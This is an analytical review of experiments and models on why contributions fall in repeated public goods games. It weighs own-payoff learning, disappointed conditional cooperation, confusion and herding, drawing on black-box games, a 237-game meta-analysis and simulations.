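### A black box with no other people in it

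In the original black box, players unknowingly affect what the others can learn. If several people reduce their contributions, everyone's payoff falls, and a player who has just made a sensible cut may conclude that it was a mistake. In their 2022 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West removed this influence by grouping each participant with computerised players that contributed a random 0 to 20 coins each round. The computerised players never learned, so any trend in a participant's choices had to come from their own learning.

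The experiment had 222 participants in Oxford, aged 18 to 81. It varied group size and the marginal per capita return, and compared the results with earlier black-box games in which the hidden groupmates were human.

The payoff formula determines how hard it is to learn in each version. The third column of the table gives the chance that a player who contributes 10 coins fewer than in the last round will earn more, if groupmates choose at random. The other columns give average contributions in the final round, out of 20 coins.

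| Group size | Return | Chance that a 10-coin cut pays | Humans, 16 rounds | Computers, 16 rounds | Computers, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 90% | 3.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 3 | 0.8 | 58% | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 70% | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

People learned quickly when contributing less usually raised their payoff. In the other two versions, they still contributed about half of their coins after 16 rounds, as if they had learned nothing. With a high return, each coin contributed costs only 0.2 coins net, so mistakes lower the payoff only slightly, while a large group makes the payoff noisier. After 40 rounds, contributions in both versions were clearly lower, so people could learn there too, but more slowly.

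Participants' stated beliefs moved in the same direction. With a return of 0.8, people who thought there was a best number to contribute gave it as 8.9 on average after 16 rounds and 3.5 after 40. These averages exclude the nearly half of participants in each version of that game who thought there was no best number.

Burton-Chellew and West found no significant difference in contributions between playing with human groupmates and playing with computerised ones in any version of the game. In the easiest version, final contributions were 3.0 with humans and 4.7 with computers, so the experiment may have missed a modest difference. Contributions can still fall a long way without imitation, herding or disappointment, because they did so among participants playing with computers, who had nobody to copy and whose groupmates never became less generous.

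Researchers can also use the black box to test whether payoff learning alone can explain a decline in an ordinary game. Black-box players in groups of 12, for example, learned slowly, so if people who know the rules stop contributing within a few rounds in a group that size, they must be using something besides their own payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West had made a related comparison of 237 published games in 2021, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, and found that contributions declined more slowly where groups or returns were larger.

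All of these public goods experiments come from Burton-Chellew and various colleagues, and the 2015 and 2016 analyses use the same choices, so those two don't independently confirm each other. A separate team, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), found a similar effect of payoff information in a different kind of game. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, they had people interact in a competitive environment and varied how much people knew about their own payoffs. People with more payoff information cooperated less in the long run. Everyone began with naive rules of thumb and later replaced them with better adapted ones, but people who knew more about their payoffs were less likely to switch to rules that favoured cooperation.

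## Do contributions fall because people learn, or because conditional cooperators are disappointed?

The usual fall in contributions has two main explanations. One is that people start out unsure or mistaken about what pays, and give less as they learn that giving costs them money. The other is that people understand the game and are willing to give if others do, but are disappointed when the others give less than they expected. Black-box players stop giving without knowing that anyone else is involved, so learning alone can produce a decline. But learning could still be a minor influence in ordinary games, where players know about one another.

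### How fast should contributions fall?

Fischbacher and Gächter's players were willing to give, on average, 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave. They started by giving about 8 tokens. If everyone expects the others to repeat their last contribution, the average contribution falls from 8 to 4.4, then to 2.8 and 2.1, and settles near 1.7. Contributions fall in this calculation because people are willing to give less than they expect from others, not because they learn anything about the game. In the experiment, contributions fell more slowly, by about 0.64 tokens a round, as they would if people revised their expectations gradually.

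This calculation does not include group size or the marginal per capita return. They also make no difference to people who give less because they resent earning less than a free-rider, since the gap between two players' earnings always equals the gap between their contributions. If disappointment causes the decline, contributions should therefore fall at the same rate in every linear game, as long as people's willingness to match others stays the same.

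Learning from payoffs depends on both numbers. Let $a$ be the marginal per capita return and $n$ the group size. A player who starts with $e$ tokens and contributes $g$, while the others contribute $S$ in total, earns

$$\pi = e - (1-a)\,g + a\,S.$$

The others' contributions act as noise that hides the cost of giving. If all players' contributions vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between a player's own contribution and payoff is

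$$\rho = -\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{(1-a)^2 + a^2(n-1)}}.$$

In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West use a simpler measure called influence, which is the share of a player's possible payoff range that the player controls. In a group of three with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, a player's own choice can change their payoff by 12 tokens and the other two can change it by 16, so influence is 12/28, or 43%.

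| Group size | Return | Influence | Correlation | Others' total gain from one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | −0.73 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 33% | −0.65 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | −0.41 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | −0.17 | 1.6 |

A player's own contribution explains 53% of the variation in payoffs in the first row, 17% in the group of twelve and 3% in the last row (these shares are the squared correlations). If people learn from payoffs, contributions should fall fastest in the first row and slowest in the last.

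### The 237 games

Burton-Chellew and West tested this prediction on published experiments. They searched a database and earlier reviews for linear public goods games that lasted at least five rounds, treated all players alike and did not allow punishment, rewards or communication. Many of these games were control treatments in experiments about something else. The final set contains 237 games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants, groups of 2 to 100 people and returns from 0.02 to 0.8.

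They took the average contribution in each round, often by reading it off a published graph, and estimated how fast it fell. Their regression lets each study and each game have its own starting level and trend. It also controls for the number of rounds, whether players knew which round was the last, whether groups stayed together, and what players saw after each round. Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and when returns were lower, as the learning account predicts.

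In the main regression, the coefficient on influence is −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.58 to −0.31), but the unit of influence is not given. If influence runs from 0 to 1, raising it from 12% to 43% would speed up the decline in contributions by only 0.14 percentage points a round. If the unit is ten percentage points, the same increase would speed it up by 1.4 points a round.

Another regression is easier to interpret. Burton-Chellew and West simulated the correlation between contributions and payoffs for each combination of group size and return, with groupmates who chose at random. This correlation predicted the decline in contributions better than influence did, with a coefficient of 2.47 (1.84 to 3.09), apparently in percentage points a round. Applied to the correlations in the table, the coefficient implies that at a return of 0.4, contributions should fall about 0.8 points a round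 faster in groups of three than in groups of twelve. In groups of three, they should fall about 1.4 points a round faster at a return of 0.4 than at 0.8. These differences are substantial, since the average decline across all the games was 2.4 points a round.

In the common design with four players and a return of 0.4, the same coefficient implies a decline 1.6 points faster than in a game where contributions and payoffs were unrelated. By this rough estimate, payoff learning could account for more than half of a typical decline. The estimate assumes that the relationship is causal and stays linear down to a correlation of zero.

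Another ten games had a return above 1, so selfish and generous people who understood them should have given everything from the start. Average contributions started at 66%, then rose faster, or fell less, in the games where players had more influence. The disappointment explanation does not predict this, though the evidence comes from only ten games with 255 players.

Players in 27 of the 237 games could see what each groupmate had given and earned. Influence did not significantly predict the decline in these games, and contributions generally fell faster than in the other games. Burton-Chellew and West explain that players can learn by comparing groupmates, because those who give less always earn more than the others in their group. That would help even people whose own payoffs were too noisy to learn from. Copying successful groupmates would produce the same pattern, so the 237-game analysis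 contains some evidence for imitation as well as own-payoff learning.

### What a comparison across studies can miss

Concern for others could also make contributions fall more slowly in large groups and at high returns, because each token then benefits others more. The last column of the table shows this benefit. If people care about it, contributions should fall most slowly in the group of twelve, whereas learning predicts the slowest decline in the group of three with a return of 0.8. Burton-Chellew and West fitted several models based on concern for others, including one that used the total benefit to others, and none predicted the decline as well as influence. When they tried every combination of group size, return and round number, the best-fitting rival was a model in which both larger groups and higher returns slow the decline, which learning also predicts.

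This comparison assumes that the shares of conditional cooperators and free-riders are the same at every group size and return, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the Isaac, Walker and Thomas data, people gave more at the higher return even in the first round, before anyone could have learned from payoffs. However, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that higher returns did not significantly raise contributions when people decided only once.

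Group size and return were also not assigned at random across the 129 studies. Laboratories that run large groups may recruit different people or explain the game differently, and controlling for each study's own trend removes only part of this problem. The data are also averages, and a group's average can fall steadily either because everyone slowly learns or because one disappointed member after another stops giving. The 237 games are good evidence that learning affects the speed of the decline, but they don't rule out disappointment.

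### Do conditional cooperators stay conditional cooperators?

The disappointment account assumes that people's willingness to match others stays the same while their expectations fall. Fischbacher and Gächter's regression supports this, but each person in their experiment filled in the table only once.

*The stability of conditional cooperation* reports an experiment in which 134 people in Trento played in pairs for ten periods, with a new random partner each time. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 of them to the partner, who received three times the amount. In every period, before learning who would move first, everyone stated how they would respond to each possible transfer. Someone who received a full transfer would earn 300 by transferring all their own tokens in return and 400 by keeping them.

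About two thirds of the players began as conditional cooperators. Of those who at first matched their partner's transfer exactly, only 30% still chose that type of response most often in the last five periods. Of those who at first gave nothing, whatever their partner did, 77% stayed with that choice. Many conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, and almost nobody changed the other way.

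The researchers also asked players what they expected their partners to do. The odds of choosing a conditionally cooperative response fell by about 21% each period when the regression left out these expectations, and by about 16% when it included them. Falling expectations therefore explain less than half of the trend, which is hard to reconcile with disappointment alone.

Conditional cooperators might also give up when they discover that other people would not return their cooperation. To test this, the researchers showed some first movers how their partner had planned to respond to every possible transfer. Seeing these plans did not speed up the switch to defection, so learning that giving costs money seems the more likely cause. The researchers also mention that people may have cooperated early on to influence later partners and stopped as the end approached.

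These results differ from Fischbacher and Gächter's partly because people who restate their choices every period, after seeing their earnings, have more opportunity to think about those choices. Some of Fischbacher and Gächter's players may also have decided to give less, then lowered their expectations of others because they assumed others would do the same. Expectations would then account for the decline in contributions in a regression without having caused it.

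### Planted contributors

Suri and Watts provide better evidence that other people's contributions matter, because they controlled some of those contributions. In 30 of their experiments, they replaced 4 of the 24 people on a network with computer players, without telling the others. The computer players gave either all 10 of their points or nothing in every round, and nearly everyone had one computer player among their five neighbours. People gave more when that neighbour gave everything and less when it gave nothing.

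A planted full contributor also raised each neighbour's earnings by 4 points a round, compared with a planted player who gave nothing. Directional learners would not respond to this, because they react to changes in their payoff and the extra 4 points were the same every round. But people who repeat any choice that earns more than they aspire to might, since the extra points could leave them satisfied with a high contribution. The experiment therefore supports conditional cooperation or herding but does not rule out every kind of own-payoff learning.

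In another 20 experiments, Suri and Watts placed the full contributors in adjacent pairs to see whether their influence would spread. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games. Conditional cooperation could easily be too weak to spread this far. If one of five neighbours gives an extra point, the neighbours' average rises by 0.2 points. Someone with Fischbacher and Gächter's average slope then gives only 0.085 points more, which that person's other neighbours would hardly notice. People next to two full contributors also gave less than people next to one, which Suri and Watts attribute to the temptation to free-ride on generous neighbours.

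Their data on experienced players are a bigger problem for the learning account. Participants came from a panel of 152 people, some of whom played as many as 40 games of ten rounds each. On average, these people contributed about as much as newcomers. Someone who has learned that giving costs money should not need to learn it again in every game, whereas conditional cooperators can be disappointed again by each new set of neighbours.

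Self-interested players who understand the game could also behave this way, if they give early to encourage their neighbours and stop towards the end. A similar debate concerns the restart effect, in which contributions recover when the experimenter unexpectedly restarts the game. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, the summary of a talk, attributes the recovery to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about payoffs. Mistaken beliefs are a less convincing explanation for people who have already played 40 games.

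### The dispute over confusion

The learning account assumes that people are confused at first, so researchers have tried to measure how many are. One method is to have people play with computerised groupmates, as Houser and Kurzban (2002) did in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*. They used what people still gave to the computers to estimate that confusion accounts for about half of all cooperation in the standard game.

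In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave people more training before they played. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of free-riders, conditional cooperators and other types also differed. The researchers conclude that social preferences play a crucial role and suggest that people who gave to computers may have been following a social norm.

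Wang and colleagues' two experiments modified an earlier one by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, but tested understanding with a different question. Wang and colleagues asked how much someone should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had given 30 units in total. Only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other got this wrong. Burton-Chellew's team asked whether the best amount to give in a single round depends on what the others give. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the trained participants in the second experiment got that question wrong.

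That is almost the same failure rate that Burton-Chellew and Guérin found with this question. The training therefore seems to have taught people what to do in one example without teaching them that the answer is always zero. Wang and colleagues don't consider Burton-Chellew's question directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. Strømland and colleagues reply that someone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly, and that some people may think their choice can influence the others within the same round. They also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question similar to the one Wang and colleagues used, even after passing a quiz.

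Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that training had reduced confusion. They add that people still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues argue in *Reply to Strømland et al.* that experimenters should minimise confusion, and in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* that experimenters should not use confusion to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but most existing data come from people with less training.

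Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, explicitly told some participants but not others which strategies maximise their own income and the group's income. The information had no significant effect on participants' willingness to match others' contributions, or on their contributions and expectations in a repeated game. If many people contribute only because they don't know which strategy earns them the most, telling them should have reduced contributions. Some participants may not have believed or absorbed the information, but the result still counts against a simple version of the confusion hypothesis.

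Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from games that hide information. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), compared a limited-information game with a standard one and found that simple learning could not produce the changes in contributions usually attributed to conditional cooperators. This is compatible with the similar declines in the black-box and standard games, because average contributions may be similar even when players respond differently to their groupmates.

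The difference between playing with humans and with computers is good evidence that some giving depends on other people being involved, but it does not show that disappointment is why people stop giving. Someone may start giving out of goodwill and stop after noticing how much it costs.

### Allowing for both

A model that includes both social preferences and learning could estimate how much of the fall in contributions is due to each. Janssen and Ahn (2006), in *Learning, signaling, and social preferences in public-good games*, fitted several such models to experimental data. In the model that fitted best, players form beliefs about the others and take into account that the others are learning too. But Janssen and Ahn concluded that researchers still lacked a powerful way to choose between models.

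*Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games* (2019) reports that people's preferences and beliefs together explain more than 50% of the variation in contributions. The unexplained variation includes chance and everything else the model leaves out, so it is not an estimate of own-payoff learning. Learning could also account for more than the unexplained variation, since people may revise their stated beliefs and preferences as they learn what pays.

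Cotla and Petrie attribute contributions to both social preferences and learning in a 2019 working paper, *Social preferences and payoff-based learning explain contributions in repeated public goods games*. They use a person's first contribution as a proxy for their social preferences. Learning during the game cannot have affected this contribution, because nobody has received feedback yet. But a confused person may also give a lot in the first round, and their mistake would then look like generosity. A model that uses this proxy could therefore overstate the role of preferences in early contributions, while still attributing the later fall to learning.

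*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) uses the same proxy, people's first contributions, to describe its sample. The 2,938 people in the sample made 50,390 decisions in games of 7 to 30 rounds. By this proxy, 14% were free-riders, 58% were conditional cooperators and 28% were full contributors.

Hausladen and colleagues then grouped people whose contributions followed similar paths, even if the changes came in different rounds. To interpret the groups, they used inverse reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement-learning model predicts how a player will learn to behave given a reward, such as money. The inverse method is used to infer rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Their model allows each player to switch between two sets of rewards, which they call a cooperative and a defective intention.

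Hausladen and colleagues classify 21.4% of people as "Switchers", who change intention in nearly half of all rounds and respond only weakly to their groupmates. Switchers made up 41% of players in the 7-round games, 34% in the 10-round games, 10% in the 20-round games and none in the 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people explore at first and settle down with experience, which would fit own-payoff learning. However, different people played the short and long games, so this comparison doesn't show the same people settling down. Someone who chose high or low contributions by tossing a coin would also switch half the time, so some Switchers may be choosing at random.

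Another group of players in the 10-round games gave nearly everything until some point and then became free-riders. They may have been disappointed conditional cooperators, or learners who dropped a choice once it paid less than they had hoped. Hausladen and colleagues note that the pattern resembles both kinds of rule. The groups also overlap considerably and explain only 29.5% of the variation in people's paths. Because the method infers people's rewards instead of assuming they are money, it can't separate out the share of behaviour due to own-payoff learning, and someone who learns that giving is costly will appear to have changed intention.

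### Villages where the decline was small

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, studied 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. They played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five, with 12 lempiras a round and a return of 0.4. After each round, they saw the group's result and their own earnings. The average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or roughly one percentage point a round. In this design, the correlation between contributions and payoffs is −0.60, close to that in the common four-player design, so it does not explain why the decline was less than half the average in the 237 games. Several other differences could explain it, including that the villagers did not know how many rounds there would be and that the stakes were high for them.

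The average changed little, but the gap between people widened. Contributions split early into a high and a low path, and few people moved between them. When about 60% of players gave more than the average in the first few rounds, contributions were very likely to end high.

Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that when a player's groupmates gave one lempira more on average, the player gave almost one lempira more in the next round. This would explain why early differences lasted. If one group starts at 9 lempiras and another at 5, the gap of 4 lempiras remains as long as everyone matches the others one for one. With Fischbacher and Gächter's slope of 0.425, the gap would shrink to 1.7 lempiras after one round and 0.7 after two. Some of the persistence may simply reflect differences in how much people tended to give.

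The one-for-one estimate may include some own-payoff learning, even though it seems to leave little room for it. With a return of 0.4, a player earns 1.6 lempiras more when each of four groupmates gives one more lempira. A player who had given a lot and then earned more might give a lot again because giving seemed to pay, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the response is own-payoff learning.

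## What is the herd-mentality account, and can it explain the same coefficients?

The Honduran villagers gave more when their groupmates had given more, as people would if they followed common behaviour regardless of what it earned. Hou and colleagues use this kind of herding to defend models of imitation. They accept Kirchkamp and Nagel's finding that own payoffs predict choices better than neighbours' payoffs do, but they don't conclude that people rarely copy. In their account, people use their own payoffs to judge whether a new action was worth trying, and they also copy their neighbours with little regard for what those neighbours earn.

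### Try the other action or copy a neighbour

Hou and colleagues model players on a network who either cooperate or defect. At each step, one randomly chosen player reconsiders. With some probability, this player experiments by switching to the opposite action for a set number of steps. The player then keeps the new action only if its payoff was higher than the payoff before the trial.

Otherwise, the player copies a neighbour. The chance of copying a particular neighbour is proportional to the weight

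$$w = 1-\omega+\omega\,\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the neighbour's payoff and $\omega$ is the selection intensity. At $\omega=0$ all neighbours have the same weight, so the chance of copying cooperation equals the share of neighbours who cooperate.

Suppose everyone has four neighbours, with a benefit $b=5$ and a cost $c=1$ per neighbour. Two of a player's neighbours cooperate and earn 6 and 1, while the other two defect and earn 10 and 5. At $\omega=0.01$, the cooperators' weights are 1.05 and 1.00 and the defectors' are 1.09 and 1.04, so the player copies cooperation with probability 2.05/4.18, or 49%. At $\omega=1$, the weights equal the payoffs, and the probability falls to 7/22, or 32%.

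The table shows what happens if one neighbour's payoff or action changes.

| Neighbours | Chance of copying cooperation, ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators earn 6 and 1, defectors earn 10 and 5 | 49.0% | 31.8% |
| The cooperator earning 6 earns 11 instead | 49.6% | 44.4% |
| A cooperator earning 1 replaces the defector earning 5 | 73.7% | 44.4% |

At the higher intensity, 5 extra units for a cooperating neighbour have the same effect as one more cooperating neighbour. At the lower one, the extra cooperator adds 25 percentage points and the extra payoff less than one. A regression on this player's choices would give neighbours' payoffs a very small coefficient, even though the player copied a neighbour every time. (With these payoffs, a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours earns −4 and would have a negative weight at any $\omega$ above 0.2, so $\omega=1$ only works in examples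 like this one.)

### When does a trial pay?

Own payoffs enter the model through the trials. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 10. If this player tries cooperating and the neighbours don't change, the payoff drops to 6 and the player goes back to defecting. If a third neighbour has started to cooperate by the end of the trial, the payoff is 11 and the player keeps cooperating.

Neighbours may start to cooperate because they copy the player. Suppose all four neighbours reconsider once during the trial and each copies one of their own four neighbours at random. Each has a one-in-four chance of copying this player, so by cooperating the player gains one cooperating neighbour on average. That neighbour adds $b=5$ to the player's payoff, while cooperating costs $ck=4$. By this rough calculation, cooperating raises the player's payoff when $b/c > k$, which is also when Rand and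 colleagues observed high and stable cooperation in their experiment.

A short trial ends before the neighbours have had time to react, so cooperation looks like a pure loss. In simulations with long trials, defectors switched to cooperation more often than cooperators switched to defection. With short trials, switching to defection was more common, and cooperation kept declining. Hou and colleagues suggest that this explains why some network experiments find lasting cooperation and others don't.

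They connect these unequal switching rates to similar differences among human players, but the evidence for those differences is weak. Traulsen and colleagues found rates of 28% for cooperators and 25% for defectors, and the first figure has an error of 7 percentage points, so the two rates may well be the same.

### The simulated regression

To compare their model with Kirchkamp and Nagel's result, Hou and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on simulated choices, with the log odds of cooperating as the outcome.

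| | Low selection intensity | High selection intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.885 | −1.279 |
| Present choice | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Own payoffs | 0.055 | 0.098 |
| Neighbours' payoffs | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| Simulations in which the own-payoff coefficient was larger | 100% | 94.5% |

At low intensity, one more unit of own payoff raises the odds of cooperating by 5.6%, compared with 1.4% for one more unit of neighbours' payoff. The model can therefore produce the same ordering of the two effects that Kirchkamp and Nagel found, even though its players copy one another. These estimates allow for correlation between choices, and an ordinary logistic regression gave almost the same numbers.

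But the last row weakens the case for herding. At high selection intensity, where players pay much more attention to what their neighbours earn, the own-payoff coefficient was still larger in 94.5% of the 200 simulations. Knowing only which coefficient is larger therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one version over the other. The ratio between the coefficients is more informative, since it falls from nearly 4 to just over 2 as selection intensity rises.

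The order also follows partly from the assumptions of Hou and colleagues' model, which make players very sensitive to their own payoffs and barely sensitive to anyone else's. A player keeps the action they tried after any gain, however small, while a low $\omega$ shrinks the effect of neighbours' payoffs almost to nothing.

Some of the own-payoff coefficient may not come from the trials, because a player's payoff also reflects how many neighbours cooperated. Running the regression on players who only copy would test this, but in the model such players tend to end up all cooperating or all defecting, which leaves no variation to analyse.

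### Why defectors respond less to their neighbours

Hou and colleagues also explain moody conditional cooperation by combining profit-seeking with herding. Take two players who each had two cooperating neighbours when their trials began. One was a defector earning 10 and has been trying cooperation. The other was a cooperator earning 6 and has been trying defection.

| Cooperating neighbours at the end of the trial | Player trying cooperation | Player trying defection |
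|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Earns 1 or less, returns to defection | Earns 5 or less, returns to cooperation |
| 2 | Earns 6, returns to defection | Earns 10, keeps defecting |
| 3 or 4 | Earns 11 or more, keeps cooperating | Earns 15 or more, keeps defecting |

Copying always favours cooperation when many neighbours cooperate. It therefore strengthens the effect of the trial's result after a player cooperates but opposes it after a player defects, so players respond only weakly to their neighbours after defecting.

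We can roughly estimate from the human data how much of this is herding. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues estimated that, as the number of cooperating neighbours rose from none to four, the chance of cooperating rose by 35 percentage points for players who had just cooperated and fell by 8 for those who had just defected. If herding adds the same amount in both cases, and own-payoff learning adds as much after cooperation as it subtracts after defection, then herding contributes 13.5 points and own-payoff learning 21.5.

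A player who copied a random neighbour in every round would show a rise of 100 points, so on these assumptions a rise of 13.5 points means that people copied in only about one decision in seven. The estimate would change if own-payoff learning were stronger after one action than after the other, and conditional cooperation could explain the 13.5 points just as well as herding. Still, the estimate suggests that people can respond to their neighbours in the way Hou and colleagues describe without copying them very often.

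### Is selection intensity low enough?

The herding explanation requires people to give little weight to neighbours' payoffs when they copy. Grujić and Lenaerts's Brussels experiment provides a rough check, because its payoffs were those in the example above plus 4 points for everybody. Seeing the neighbours' payoffs added about 0.04 to the log odds of switching for each point of the neighbours' lead.

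When $\omega$ is small, it means nearly the same as this slope. With $\omega=0.04$, the player in the example copies cooperation 47% of the time. Five extra units for a cooperating neighbour raise this to 49%, and one more cooperating neighbour raises it to 70%. So if people copy as the model describes, they follow actions much more than payoffs.

Traulsen and colleagues thought their estimate of selection intensity was too high for theoretical results about weak selection to apply in every case. Measured in the same way, with the cost of cooperating with one neighbour as the unit, the estimate is about 0.12. But it also includes the effect of neighbours' choices, so the true influence of payoffs is probably smaller. This part of the herding account fits the evidence fairly well.

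### What the model leaves open

Hou and colleagues show that their model resembles human behaviour in certain respects at some settings, but they do not fit the selection intensity, the length of trials or the frequency of trials to people's choices. Such a resemblance is easy to get from a model that can produce either lasting or declining cooperation depending on how long the trials are. To make the model predictive, researchers would have to measure how long people try a new action before judging it, and then check whether groups with more patient members cooperate more.

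The simulations also last much longer than any experiment. Each player reconsiders about 4,000 times on average, and the analysis discards the first half, so it describes a population that has settled down. Kirchkamp and Nagel's players made 80 choices each, and Traulsen and colleagues' players made 25. In both experiments, cooperation was falling for at least part of that time.

Separate evidence suggests that people judge new actions roughly as the model assumes. The black-box players studied by Nax and colleagues were more likely to return to their old contribution when a new one had lowered their payoff. But this is evidence of own-payoff learning, which Kirchkamp and Nagel already considered the main influence. Hou and colleagues show that a small neighbour-payoff coefficient does not rule out imitation. Their model still depends on players learning from experience, so it gives no reason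 to think experience matters less than Kirchkamp and Nagel believed.

### Herding can produce the coefficients without any learning

An older model goes further, because its players do not learn from experience at all. Schweitzer, Mavrodiev and Tessone (2012), in *How can social herding enhance cooperation?*, give each player a level of herding, $\zeta$, between 0 and 1. The chance of switching to an action is a weighted average:

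$$\text{chance} = (1-\zeta)\times\text{payoff response} + \zeta\times\text{herding response}.$$

Players' payoff response depends on what cooperation and defection would earn, given their neighbours' present choices. Defection always earns more, so this response always favours defection. Their herding response depends only on how common each action is. Neighbours' payoffs affect neither response.

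In the simplest case, the herding response to a choice equals the share of neighbours who make it. If a fraction $f$ of neighbours cooperate, both cooperators and defectors cooperate next time with probability $\zeta f$. When everyone interacts with random partners, the share of cooperators is multiplied by $\zeta$ each time the whole population updates. With $\zeta=0.9$, for example, it falls from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%. Schweitzer and colleagues found that cooperators can become the majority only if herding is strong and players' response is not proportional to the share of cooperators.

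In the declining case, a player's own payoff reveals how many neighbours cooperated, so a regression on the present choice, the latest own payoff and neighbours' payoffs would find a positive own-payoff coefficient and a neighbour-payoff coefficient of zero. The coefficients are in the same order as in Kirchkamp and Nagel's regression, but these players have learned nothing from their payoffs. Results from a measure that compares a player's payoffs from past cooperation and past defection would be harder to reproduce with this model, because its players ignore everything before the latest round.

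### Herding in groups of 100

María Pereda's *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (2024) applies herding directly to a public goods game. In its model, each player has 10 units a round and gives 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Players see how many people gave each amount in the previous round and try to behave like the group. The model does not include payoffs.

Players start with a belief about how common each contribution is, which takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution. In practice, this means that a player begins with a small number of imaginary observations, $\alpha_x$, of each contribution $x$. If $c_x$ of the $n$ people in the group then give $x$, the player gives $x$ in the next round with probability

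$$\frac{c_x+\alpha_x}{n+\alpha_0},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the total number of imaginary observations. Suppose a player starts with half an observation of each of the six amounts, so that $\alpha_0=3$. If 30 people in a group of 100 give everything, the player will do so with probability 30.5/103, or 29.6%. If nobody gives 8, the player gives 8 with probability 0.5/103, or 0.5%. With so few imaginary observations, this first update is almost the same as copying a random member of the group.

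Pereda simulated four versions of the model for 14 rounds, 100 times each with 100 players and 100 times each with 1,000.

| Version | Starting beliefs | Players who never change | Usual result with 100 players | Usual result with 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All amounts equally likely | None | Varied: low contributions in 32% of simulations, middling or higher in 31% | Similar in 98% of simulations |
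| B | Taken from an experiment | None | Contributions near half in 49% | Close to the starting beliefs in 97% |
| C | Taken from an experiment | 5% always give everything, 6% always give nothing | Most players give all or nothing in 86% | Contributions around the middle in 81% |
| D | All amounts equally likely | Same as C | Most players give all or nothing in 82% | Similar in all simulations |

Version C with 100 players looked most like the human data, in which many people also gave either everything or nothing. With 1,000 players, the polarisation largely disappeared, and Pereda considers the model a failure at that size. One explanation Pereda suggests is that people cannot keep track of so many others.

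The human-looking polarisation in the smaller groups depends on the 11% of players who never change what they give and so imitate nobody. In versions A and B, where everyone herded, the usual results were different. The players who always give nothing earn more than everyone else.

It is also unclear why polarisation should weaken in larger groups. If 11% of players always give everything or nothing and the rest copy the previous round's distribution, the share of contributions in between should shrink by about 11% a round. In version C this share starts at about 70%, so by round 14 it should be about 15%. If players carry their updated beliefs into the next round, the share shrinks more slowly. Neither calculation depends on group size. Chance makes smaller groups differ more from one another, but it should not make them this much more polarised on average. Pereda attributes the difference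 to the larger sample that players observe, but this does not seem sufficient.

### What the people in the large groups saw

The human data come from *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019), which reports online games played by Spanish volunteers. Players made one decision a day for 14 days and did not know when the game would end. The marginal per capita return was 0.1 in the groups of about 100 and 0.01 in the group of about 1,000, so the same average contribution paid each player the same amount from the pot in both group sizes.

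| Groups | Information about others' contributions | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 | Average | Around the average |
| One of 100 | Average | Around the average |
| Two of 100 | Average and distribution | Around 6 to 8 points out of 10 |
| Two of 100 | Distribution only | Split between 0 and 10 |

Polarisation appeared only in the two groups that saw the distribution without the average. Nobody in the group of 1,000 saw the distribution, but players in Pereda's model base every decision on it. So the experiment cannot show how a group of 1,000 would behave under the model's assumptions. The simulated contributions around the middle look somewhat like those of the 1,000 people, but they could not have been following the model's rule.

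The third row is a more serious problem for the model. Players in those groups saw both the distribution and the average. The average gave them no new information, since anyone could have calculated it from the distribution, so the model predicts that they should behave like players who saw only the distribution. Yet they clustered around fairly high contributions, while players who saw only the distribution split into two extremes. Pereda and colleagues regard both patterns as possible herding. If so, people followed whichever summary of the group they were shown, which a model of the distribution alone cannot capture. There were only two groups in each condition, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

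Many people did not seem to follow the group. In the two polarised groups, 46% and 50% of people made contributions that were not significantly correlated with the group's average, its most common contribution or its second most common one. In version C, by contrast, 89% of players base their choices on the group.

That comparison is weaker evidence against the herd-mentality account than it looks. With 14 decisions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant. A simulated player who picks contributions at random from the group's distribution could easily fall below that, even though every choice depends on the group. Running the same test on simulated players would show how many of them appear to ignore the group.

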